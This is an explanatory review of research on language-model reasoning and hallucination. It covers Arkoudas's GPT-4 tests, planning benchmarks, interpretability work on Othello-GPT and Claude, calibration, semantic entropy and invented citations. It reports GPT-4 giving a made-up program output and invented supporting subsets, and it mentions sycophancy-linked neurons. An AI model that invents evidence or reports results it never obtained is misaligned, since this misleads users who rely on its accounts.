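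2. When Arkoudas asked about the first condition, GPT-4 tried multiples of 4 and even numbers, failed with both 4 and −4, and wrote that there might be no solution.
3. Asked to prove it one way or the other, GPT-4 produced a "formal proof" that a solution exists. It defined a set A containing only a, and a set B containing everything in A except a. B is therefore empty, and a belongs to A but not to B. GPT-4 nevertheless wrote that everything in A is in B.
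4. When Arkoudas questioned this too, it chose "divisible by 3", "divisible by 2" and the number 3, in a world where 3 is the only number, and made the same mistake again.

Arkoudas didn't state that the first condition must hold for every x, which leaves a technical loophole. But GPT-4 didn't use it. Its first answer checked whether the condition was "universally true".

### Invented premises and contradictions

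In the greetings answer, GPT-4 draws a valid conclusion from a number it invented. For the countermodel, the question supplied all the conditions, but GPT-4's conclusion contradicts what it had written a few lines earlier. Both answers are laid out like careful reasoning, with assumptions stated and conditions ticked off, and the layout doesn't show where they go wrong.

GPT-4's answer about the eleven even numbers also came with invented evidence. No sum of even numbers is odd, so none of the subsets can add up to 37. GPT-4 wrote a short, correct program to count the subsets that do, and reported that its output was 4. The program would have output 0, so the 4 can't have come from running it. When asked to list the four subsets, GPT-4 gave sets such as {2, 35}, which added up to 37 only because each contained an odd number that wasn't on the list. After several corrections, it used only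 numbers from the list, but the sums were then 36 or 38.

Missing knowledge doesn't explain all of these failures. When GPT-4 coloured the six points, it wrongly described them as a complete network, in which every point is linked to every other. It could recite the theorem that a complete network of six points needs six colours, yet it used two. Hu and colleagues later used questions about scientists and found the same gap between having a fact and using it.

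Arkoudas accepts that such errors can loosely be called hallucination, but he distinguishes them from what he calls empirical hallucination. An empirical claim, such as Brandvoort's date of birth, is about this particular world, and a search engine can help correct it. Logical relations must hold in all possible worlds, and no web page will have the answer to a brand-new problem. He doesn't offer a theory of why models produce either kind of error.

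The distinction is useful, but Arkoudas's own examples don't all fall on one side of it. That there were five greetings is a fact about one conversation, not a truth of logic, and the whole conversation was in GPT-4's context. Errors like this are easier to catch than an invented birthday, because readers can find them by rereading the conversation, without an outside source.

### What 21 failures can show

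Arkoudas tested only GPT-4 and gives no error rates. He warns that the model may answer the same question differently another time, but says that in his experience the errors "tend to be robust". When he repeated the question about the 27 negation signs, the answers varied widely and included 50 and 54. He doesn't say how many were right.

Arkoudas expects critics to accuse him of cherry-picking and replies that the point of the test is to look for faults. A buyer who finds a flat tyre on a car won't be impressed that the other three are fine. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks GPT-4 reasons reliably enough for medicine or engineering, since a few elementary failures refute that claim.

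Arkoudas also thinks his evidence refutes a weaker claim, that GPT-4 reasons as well as an average person. His evidence can't show this, because he tested no people for comparison. One of his problems is a version of the Wason selection task, in which the solver chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that most people fail this task.

Arkoudas also argues that these mistakes differ in kind from human slips. A person who made them repeatedly, even under questioning, would lack basic concepts such as entailment, and Arkoudas would attribute that person's successes to memory or cheating. This inference is reasonable for people, whose abilities tend to be correlated, but less safe for a model. Kautz (2024), in *Tools Are All You Need*, describes the reasoning of models of that period as erratic in a non-human way, in that they solved some hard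 problems and consistently failed some easy ones.

Other researchers have also read derivations by hand and counted the errors. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) reports the results for GPT-4's solutions to 100 problems from a difficult benchmark. Of these, 34 had a conceptual error, 30 had a slip in algebra or arithmetic, 15 turned the right concepts into the wrong equations, and one misread the question. The other 20 had no errors.

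*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) supports Arkoudas's suspicion of benchmarks but counts against his verdict that GPT-4 is "utterly incapable" of reasoning. GPT-4 solved 26% of 5,000 problems in their original form, but only 10.8% when it had to solve several variants of each. More than half of its apparent skill disappeared when the details changed. Still, it solved 541 problems in every variant, which is hard to reconcile with Arkoudas's verdict, and "unreliable" would have been a fairer word.

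It is hard to be sure that a hand-made problem is new. Arkoudas says that he made up one of his puzzles, about who killed Aunt Agatha in Dreadbury Mansion, "a while back", and that his method rules out contamination conclusively. But Ramezani and Colton, in *Solving Mutilated Problems*, give nearly the same puzzle, with the same mansion, butler and premises, and trace it to a 1986 collection of problems for theorem-proving programs. TPTP's *Motivating Puzzle*, a page from a library of such problems, prints it with the answer, that Agatha killed herself. GPT-4 may well have seen the solution in training, but it blamed the butler anyway, so the overlap doesn't excuse its failure.

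The results of a hand-made test also depend on who marks it. In the South Dakota problem, Arkoudas counts as an error GPT-4's claim that Boston is slightly north of due east from Pierre, the state capital, because of the Earth's curvature. Boston is further south than Pierre, but the shortest route between them starts out about five degrees north of due east. GPT-4's explanation was muddled, and it had contradicted itself about the latitudes, but this part of its answer was defensible, which a second marker might have noticed.

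In *LLMs can't reason?*, a post on the group blog Language Log, a linguist found Arkoudas's paper consistent with their own, more limited experiments. One reader objected that the models' weakness was already well known and that Arkoudas had ignored methods for reducing it, such as letting a model answer several times and taking the most common result. His findings therefore apply to GPT-4 in ordinary conversation, not to everything developers could build with it.

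### Can a model delegate its reasoning?

Arkoudas rejects as circular the reply that a model unable to multiply could use a calculator. To delegate, a model has to break the problem into parts, choose a tool for each and combine the results, and this planning already requires reasoning. Planning is also computationally very hard, even in simplified forms, so he thought it naive to expect general-purpose language models to have any success at it.

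The argument shows that delegation takes some reasoning, but not that it takes as much as solving the original problem. A shopkeeper who can't multiply 1405 by 1421 can still see that the bill requires multiplication. The point about computational difficulty is weaker still, because it concerns the worst cases. Arkoudas accepts earlier in the paper that practical problems often have structure that makes them solvable even when the general problem is hopeless.

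Kautz tried delegation with GPT-4. In his first puzzle, Alice, Bob and Charles own three houses in a row, each with a different pet. Alice has the cat, the dog doesn't live next door to the cat, and Charles lives to the right of Alice. On its own, GPT-4 wrote down an arrangement that met every condition, then rejected it in favour of one with the dog beside the cat. Kautz next told it how to call a solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. GPT-4 translated the clues into a formula and correctly reported the solver's result. (Bob and Charles could also swap houses, which GPT-4 didn't mention. The solver had found one solution, and nobody had asked whether it was the only one.)

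GPT-4 at first got two further problems wrong. In one, it left out the unstated assumptions of such puzzles. In the other, it listed the statement it was supposed to prove as an assumption. After Kautz explained each type of problem in a few sentences, GPT-4 wrote correct formulas. A person therefore supplied some of the reasoning, as Arkoudas would have predicted. Arkoudas had also already allowed that a single call to a solver might work for toy problems. But Kautz's explanations were general, and GPT-4 could apply them to other puzzles of the same type.

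Later results are a more direct answer to the argument, because models have learned to plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested several models without tools on 360 newly generated tasks, such as rearranging stacks of blocks or delivering packages. A separate program checked every plan. They also ran each task with all the names replaced by random strings, so that models couldn't rely on the meaning of words like "truck".

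| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best specialised planning program | 234 | 234 |

The older models fit Arkoudas's description. GPT-4.1 lost its few successes when the words became meaningless, as expected of a skill based on surface patterns. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 successes. It could still recognise four of the eight types of task from their structure, so memory may have helped there. On the four types it never recognised, its successes fell only from 141 to 134.

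These models are still far from perfect planners. Gemini failed nearly a third of the tasks, used vastly more computing power than the specialised program, and only had to find a workable plan, not the shortest one. Tools can also make up for weaker planning. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 did much better on a set of planning problems when it could delegate to formal planning software, solving every problem in three of the four groups. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% with or without the software. Delegation helped the weaker planner more, which is the opposite of what the circularity argument predicts.

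### How the verdict has aged

Lists of a model's failures tend to go out of date quickly. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 succeeded on 15 problems that a prominent critic of language models had used to show GPT-3's weaknesses. Arkoudas seems to have been aware of this risk, as he limited his verdict to GPT-4 "at present". He thought it implausible, but not impossible, that a system built on a language model would come to reason as well as a trained engineer, and he wanted tests to decide the question.

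By November 2026, Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Arkoudas considers mathematical proof the clearest case of deduction, so by his own definition the best language models can now reason, and at a very high level.

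Arkoudas's rejection of the parrot label has held up better. Nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to repeat, and stitching together likely phrases is a hopeless way to find one. Bender and Koller's narrower claim about meaning is harder to test with a proof. Lean checks proofs purely by their form, without understanding what a prime number is, so a defender of their argument could say that mathematics is where a system can do the most with form alone. But that defender would have to give up any suggestion that a system without meaning must be a poor reasoner.

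Arkoudas also correctly predicted that proof checking would become more important if models kept improving. He wrote that developers might require models to express their reasoning in a notation that a program can check. Lean's timeline for January 2026 includes AxiomProver, which solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates.

Proof checking can catch both faults in GPT-4's answers, invented premises and unjustified steps. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes his own checks of the 175,187 files. One check listed every axiom that the main theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard ones. An invented premise, such as the seven greetings, would have appeared in that list. Two other checks tested the steps, one using Lean's own checking program and the other a separately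 written one. Either would have rejected a claim like "everything in A is in B". The Lean communities also confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the Riemann hypothesis and not just a similar statement.

The demand for right answers for the right reasons therefore survives, but it now involves two separate requirements, that the reasons be valid and that people be able to follow them. A machine can now confirm that the reasons are valid, even in a proof far too long for anyone to read. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft that aimed to explain the proof in the style of ordinary mathematics, but it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Arkoudas wanted a derivation to serve as an explanation, and a correct proof doesn't automatically do that.

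The success also belongs to Claude, Alpöge and the checker together. Lean rejects invalid steps, so the finished proof doesn't show how many of them Claude proposed. When a model argues in ordinary prose, as it does in nearly every answer people read, no such program rejects bad steps before they reach the reader.

In 2023, Arkoudas expected search engines to keep models from inventing facts and thought logical errors would be much harder to prevent. For problems that can be stated formally, logical errors now look easier to prevent than invented facts, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from its premises. No comparable program can confirm that Ilse Brandvoort was born on 19 September. A reader has to find a document and check whether it supports the claim.

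## Whether invented facts show that a model understands nothing

The same kind of model that helps prove theorems can still make up Ilse Brandvoort's birthday, and critics often treat the made-up birthday as more revealing than the proofs. They reason roughly that a stochastic parrot would invent facts, that language models invent facts, and that language models are therefore stochastic parrots.

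Invented facts don't prove that a model understands nothing, even if a model without understanding would produce them, because the model may be guessing. A student who knows what a birthday is, but doesn't know Brandvoort's and has to write down a date, will choose a plausible one and almost certainly get it wrong.

An observation can still support an explanation without proving it, and probability theory gives the amount:

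odds after = odds before × P(invention | parrot) / P(invention | guesser)

Here P(invention | parrot) is the probability of an invented answer if the model is a parrot, and P(invention | guesser) is the probability if it understands the question but lacks the fact. Suppose someone starts by considering the two equally likely. A parrot would give a wrong date nearly every time, and so would a guesser that had to answer, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay even. If a guesser would say "I don't know" half the time, the ratio is about 2, and one invented date makes the parrot twice as likely as the guesser.

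An invented fact is evidence against understanding only to the extent that understanding the question would have led the model to decline to answer. Understanding probably has little effect on whether a model declines, because the usual scoring of tests rewards guesses either way.

Better evidence has to come from tests where the two explanations predict different results. If a model has only patterns of words, its network should contain no usable record of the situation the words describe, and its answers should become much less accurate when a question is worded in an unfamiliar way. If it understands the question but lacks a fact, its network could well contain such a record, and perhaps also some sign that the fact is missing.

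### A board inside the network

The best-known search for such a record uses the board game Othello, in which players place black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of games. The network's vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and its only task was to predict the next move. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board.

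After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and retrained the network.

They then looked for the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input. They used a probe, a small separate network trained to detect some property from those activations. The best probe was wrong about whether a square was empty, black or white 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time.

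A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the board:

1. They gave Othello-GPT part of a game and recorded the board that the probe found.
2. They adjusted the activations until the probe reported one square differently, for example a black disc on E6 instead of a white one.
3. They let the network finish its computation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

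Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The average would have been 2.68 if the edits had made no difference. The edits worked just as well on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 if the edits had made no difference. A table of which moves tend to follow which has no entry for the colour of a disc, and it would provide no basis for predicting moves on an impossible board.

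Later work has strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the same network represents the board in a simpler, linear form. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

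This is awkward for Bender and Koller's argument that form can't teach meaning, since Othello-GPT was trained only on form. They could fairly reply that a list of moves completely determines the board, whereas no list of sentences determines what a coconut looks like. But they would still have to accept that a network trained to predict sequences can end up with a record of what the sequences describe.

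Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 112,000 tournament games. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, yet the board could be recovered from its internal state with an error rate of only 9.4% using the best probe, far better than with an untrained network. Someone who saw only the illegal moves might have wrongly concluded that the model had no internal board. Inferring from invented facts that a language model understands nothing risks the same mistake.

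### From Dallas to Austin

Othello is much simpler than the world people write about. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for similar intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable copy of the network from 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas or state capitals. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows which features raised or lowered the activity of others on the way to the next token. The copy is imperfect, so the researchers treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by turning features up or down in the original model.

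In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". As in the Othello edit, changing the intermediate step changed the answer to match. But the graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so both a memorised association and a two-step inference contributed to the original answer.

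### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

The same researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer. When they had it continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When it was acting as a chat assistant and they asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of such a person.

In the graph for the apology, features that respond to almost any request in a chat activated a group of "can't answer" features, so the model seems to withhold an answer by default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features connected with him activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model wrote "Basketball".

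The researchers could deliberately make the model invent an answer. When they turned up the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in some cases chess. When they turned those features down in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes answered with a word such as "Hypothetical".

The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined to answer. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and turning them down far enough made the model decline here too. The model had recognised his name, but that didn't guarantee it could recall a paper he wrote.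 Similarly, a few web pages about Ilse Brandvoort might make her name familiar to a model even if it can't recall her birthday.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found something similar in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They sorted players, films, cities and songs by whether the model could recall facts about them, then looked for directions in its activations that separated the two groups. A "known" direction responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and an "unknown" direction responded to the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine". Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions, while strengthening the "known" direction made it invent details about a non-existent basketball player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

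The researchers found these directions in a model that had only been pretrained, but the directions also controlled refusals in the finished chat model. Apparently, the network learned to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones through prediction alone, and post-training then linked this distinction to refusing to answer.

These experiments explain some inventions better than the parrot description does, because they identify a check that failed and show that repairing it prevents the error. But they don't show much understanding, since a program that counted how often each name occurs in the training text could also tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. The graphs also give a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, and their edits had to be strong. For instance, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model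 decline the question about Jordan.

### Confidence and accuracy

Recognising a name is a crude guide to whether an answer is right. Calibration studies offer a finer test by comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. If a model is 90% confident in 100 answers and gets 70 right, and 60% confident in another 100 and gets 60 right, its calibration error is (0.2 + 0)/2, or 0.1.

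Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. The researchers also trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Models trained only on trivia gave estimates that helped identify which arithmetic and programming problems they could solve, though the percentages were often inaccurate. The estimates also rose when the prompt included a relevant source document, although the training prompts had never included one.

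A model could learn to predict which questions it will answer correctly just by recognising hard ones. To check, the researchers compared two models of about equal ability with different pretraining text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the estimates partly reflected what each model had learned.

Post-training tends to damage calibration, as it did in GPT-4. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On a standard multiple-choice test, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised calibration error by 0.13. For Gemma 3 4B, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.38.

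Pretraining favours good calibration because correcting a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy improves its predictions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that this calibration extends from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. A system that only predicts text can therefore become calibrated, so calibration is weak evidence of understanding, even though it resembles self-knowledge. It does show that a recalled date and an invented one differ inside the network, even when the sentences stating them look equally certain.

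### Semantic entropy

That difference is hard to see in the probability of a single sentence, because one fact has many wordings. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" divide the probability among them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. Software asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely they are spread:

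H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more groups. The table applies the formula to four made-up sets of eight answers.

| Question | Eight answers | Groups by meaning | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Shannon's birthday | 30 April, in four different wordings | 8 | 0 |
| A half-remembered birthday | One date four times, two others twice each | 4, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
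| Ilse Brandvoort's birthday | Eight different dates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away | "Walk", in eight different wordings | 8 | 0 |

The calculation for the half-remembered birthday is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. For Shannon, if each wording occurs twice, grouping by wording instead of meaning would give 2 and make a well-known fact look doubtful.

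*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the method as a possible safety check for medical use, since it needs no retraining and consistently detected errors better than token probabilities did. Its main weakness is that it misses errors the model repeats. In the last row of the table, the model is wrong about the car wash every time, so its answers agree and the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to confabulations, meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary.

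The scatter in Brandvoort's row is what we would expect if the model were guessing. But a stochastic parrot could also produce it, if its training text mentioned Shannon's birthday many times and Brandvoort's hardly ever. Semantic entropy is therefore more useful for detecting invented facts than for determining what kind of system produced them.

### Looking for hallucination in the activations

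Several recent studies look for signs of hallucination inside the network. Their usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, trained detectors on six open models with between 4 and 70 billion weights. The detectors used fewer than one neuron in a thousand and told right from wrong answers to trivia questions in 70% to 84% of cases, compared with 56% to 68% for detectors that used the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine, accuracy was 97% for Llama 3.3 70B but only 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which was worse than with random neurons. Amplifying the selected neurons generally made models accept more false premises and abandon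 more correct answers when a user objected. The researchers conclude that the neurons reflect a general tendency to go along with requests, and that inventing an answer is one example of this tendency.

In 2026, other groups tested these neurons more stringently. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the detection in Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web users. However, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma closely tracked others the procedure had not selected, so the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. Switching off the nine "hallucination neurons" for trivia lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. If these neurons were a main cause of invented answers, one would expect accuracy to rise, or at least not to fall.

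The detectors also transfer badly between subjects. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained them on six subjects in five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The average AUROC was 0.78 on the subject used for training and 0.56 on the others. They conclude that hallucination has no single signature in the network. However, their subjects included judging the tone of financial news and spotting security flaws in code, where a wrong answer is a misjudgement rather than an invented fact, so it would be surprising if one detector worked for all six.

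*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more encouraging results for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of true and false statement also worked on the others, but they failed to detect sycophantic answers. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each. There may therefore be a shared signal that researchers miss when they train on one subject. Poor transfer can also result from differences in hallucination rates between subjects. In *HalluScan* (2026), the rates ran from 2.5% on commonsense questions to 93% on scientific ones, so a threshold that suited one subject was badly wrong for another.

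It is also unclear how much the activations add to what an outsider could work out from the answers. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a detector from the question, the text of the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. Adding activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B raised the AUROC by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The gain was only about 0.004 when the models had to recall identifiers of security weaknesses, but the detector was already nearly perfect on that test.

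*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run their input through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the activations added little to predictions of whether an answer was right based on the question's difficulty and other simple clues. But they could still be used to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. This is better evidence of an internal signal, because difficulty can't explain a difference between two answers to the same question.

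These results all come from open models, most of them small, because outsiders can't read the activations of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The results support the modest claim that many open models carry some information about whether an answer is likely to be wrong.

### Shortcuts and rewording

Shortcut learning gives critics better evidence that a model lacks understanding than invented birthdays do. The model learns to rely on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer, even when the cue leads to a wrong one. For example, a model asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to wash a car may recommend walking because the distance is short.

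Hu and colleagues designed their July 2026 study to set such associations against reasoning. With little time to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of their questions about pairs of similar scientists. In 61% of those errors, it had correctly answered two separate questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. In each of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the model got both separate questions wrong in at most 5.5% of its errors. A strong association with the wrong scientist can explain most of these failures, unlike guessing for lack of a fact.

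The same study contains evidence on the other side. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations made no errors in 2,925 questions, and the worst got 3.4% wrong. A system that only followed associations should still have made many mistakes. The models could evidently compare two people when given the facts, but often failed to do so from memory. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, and every model had a lower error rate on those than on the rest, so the models were not simply choosing the more famous name.

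People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", even though they know that the ark was Noah's. Few would conclude from this that they don't understand the story. That conclusion would be more reasonable if they made such mistakes constantly, so the error rate matters, and it varied widely among the models in this study.

These errors are also hard to detect from the model's outputs and activations alone. For answers from Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53, close to chance, and detectors based on activations scored between 0.57 and 0.66. A program that checked the answers against the scientists' full profiles scored 0.99.

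Changing how a question is presented can also affect a model's accuracy and confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models became less accurate and less well calibrated when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user, then asked whether it was true. On average, the models gave "true" a probability 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be their own. The source of an answer doesn't affect whether Kampala is the capital of Uganda, so the model's stated confidence must depend partly on something other than the facts. GPT-4's apparent skill at mathematics fell by more than half when researchers varied the details of the problems.

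Unlike the invented birthday, such failures are evidence against understanding, because a system that understood the question would have avoided them. But they are evidence only about a particular model's understanding of a particular kind of question, and the best models now make far fewer such errors.

### Does capability bring reliability?

Conversely, a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may still be unreliable about simple facts. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, answers about 12% of the questions in AA-Omniscience incorrectly.

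A mathematician can derive a theorem from what is already known, but nobody can derive Brandvoort's birthday. More reasoning can help a model use the facts it has, but it can't supply a missing one. In the test with pairs of scientists, more reasoning reduced Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%. It doesn't always help, even when the facts are available. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 73 errors with less reasoning and 92 with more, although a difference of that size could be chance.

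Some methods that make models more capable also make their confidence less informative. In the six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, post-training raised accuracy but worsened calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but not when they first wrote out their reasoning, a technique that often improves results in mathematics. They argue that a model can be calibrated only if it can predict its own answer before it starts to write, which is difficult when the answer depends on a long calculation.

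Capability is still relevant. The larger models in Kadavath and colleagues' study were better calibrated, and models that have stored more facts have fewer gaps to fill. But a user who sees a model solve a hard problem learns very little about whether the next date it gives is right.

### What an invented fact can show

When a model invents a birthday, it has answered without having the fact, and nothing in its training or the software around it has prevented this. That is a serious fault for someone who needs the date. But it is hardly evidence about whether the model understands anything, since someone could understand birthdays, engineers and the calendar perfectly and still not know when Brandvoort was born.

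Other inventions are more informative. When GPT-4 counted seven greetings in a conversation that contained five, it had all the evidence it needed, and a system that understood the question should have got it right. In the odds formula, P(invention | guesser) is close to 1 for the birthday and much lower for the greetings. Even so, the miscount shows only that the model failed to apply an idea once. The tournament version of Othello-GPT made illegal moves even though its network contained a fairly accurate representation of the board, and understanding in language models may well be partial in the same way.

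None of this refutes Bender and Koller's strict claim. They define meaning by people's communicative intents, and an internal board or a "can't answer" feature is not an intent. But invented facts don't support their claim either, because on their definition a model trained only on text would understand nothing even if every date it gave were correct.

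## What a citation must establish, and why some cited works do not exist

If an answer cites a source for a date, the reader can check the date there without settling whether the model understands dates. But a citation grounds an answer only if several things are true.

Suppose a user asks whether heavy lorries can cross one of Ilse Brandvoort's bridges. The model answers, "Yes. According to the county's 2019 inspection report, the bridge passed a load test at 40 tonnes." The table lists the conditions this citation must meet to ground the answer. Each row gives a way to fail one condition while meeting all those above it.

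| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The work exists | The county published no inspection report in 2019 |
| It says what the answer reports | The report exists but records a test at 14 tonnes |
| What it says supports the claim | The report records a 40-tonne test, but of only one of the bridge's three spans |
| The model relied on it | The test covered the whole bridge, but the model produced "40 tonnes" from memory and attached the report afterwards |
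| It is true and current | The model took the figure from the report, but the inspectors misread a gauge, or rust has weakened the bridge since |

Researchers call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that document when it produced the statement. A reader who opens the report and finds the 40-tonne test has good evidence, wherever the model got the number. But few readers open every source, so faithfulness matters too. If a model attaches sources to answers it already has, the citations that readers check are weaker evidence that the others are correct.

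Even if nobody ever wrote the report, the bridge might carry 40-tonne lorries perfectly well. The answer would then be true but ungrounded.

The existence of the cited work is the easiest of these conditions to check, and researchers have measured it on a far larger scale than the others.

### How a model composes a reference

Without retrieval, a model writes a reference the way it writes everything else, one token at a time. An author's surname makes some subjects more likely, the subject makes some journals more likely, and the journal and year narrow down the volume number. Each part fits the parts before it, but no step checks that a work with all these parts exists. Three chatbots similarly invented dissertation titles for Adam Kalai that fitted his field.

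Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that the publisher assigns, and a model can learn only part of that code from examples of other DOIs. The DOI of Farquhar and colleagues' paper on semantic entropy contains "s41586-024-07421". The first group stands for the journal *Nature* and the second for the year 2024, and both recur in many other DOIs. The third is the article's number, which a model has to memorise. A model that has learned the pattern but not the number can write a DOI that looks valid but leads nowhere or to a different article.

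References are also prone to this kind of invention because every part has to be right. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each of six parts right (authors, title, journal, year, volume and page), and the chances were independent, it would produce a fully correct reference only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a model that gets the title of a famous paper right will probably get its authors right too. References to famous papers therefore tend to be fully correct, while references to obscure ones tend to mix right and wrong parts.

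The invented references that turn up in published papers look much as this account predicts. Fortune (2026) describes examples collected by GPTZero, a company that sells AI-text detection software. Some combine the titles and author lists of several real papers. Others match one real paper except that an author's initial has been expanded into a guessed first name, a co-author is missing or the title is reworded. In still others, the author, title and journal all seem to be made up.

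*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examines 69,557 citations from ten commercial models. Invented citations listed fewer authors than real ones, 1.81 on average. A detector that used only the text of the reference had an AUROC of 0.83 on models it had not been trained on. Agreement between models was more informative. Keeping only the citations that at least three models had given raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%, evidently because models rarely invent the same reference. The filter would probably also remove many real but obscure works, since few models would reproduce them.

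None of the models gave a formal citation in 3,030 answers where the researchers hadn't asked for one. The researchers conclude that citation hallucination is "induced, not intrinsic", because it depends on the request to cite. This is true in the narrow sense that a model can't invent references if it writes none, but its answer may still contain invented facts.

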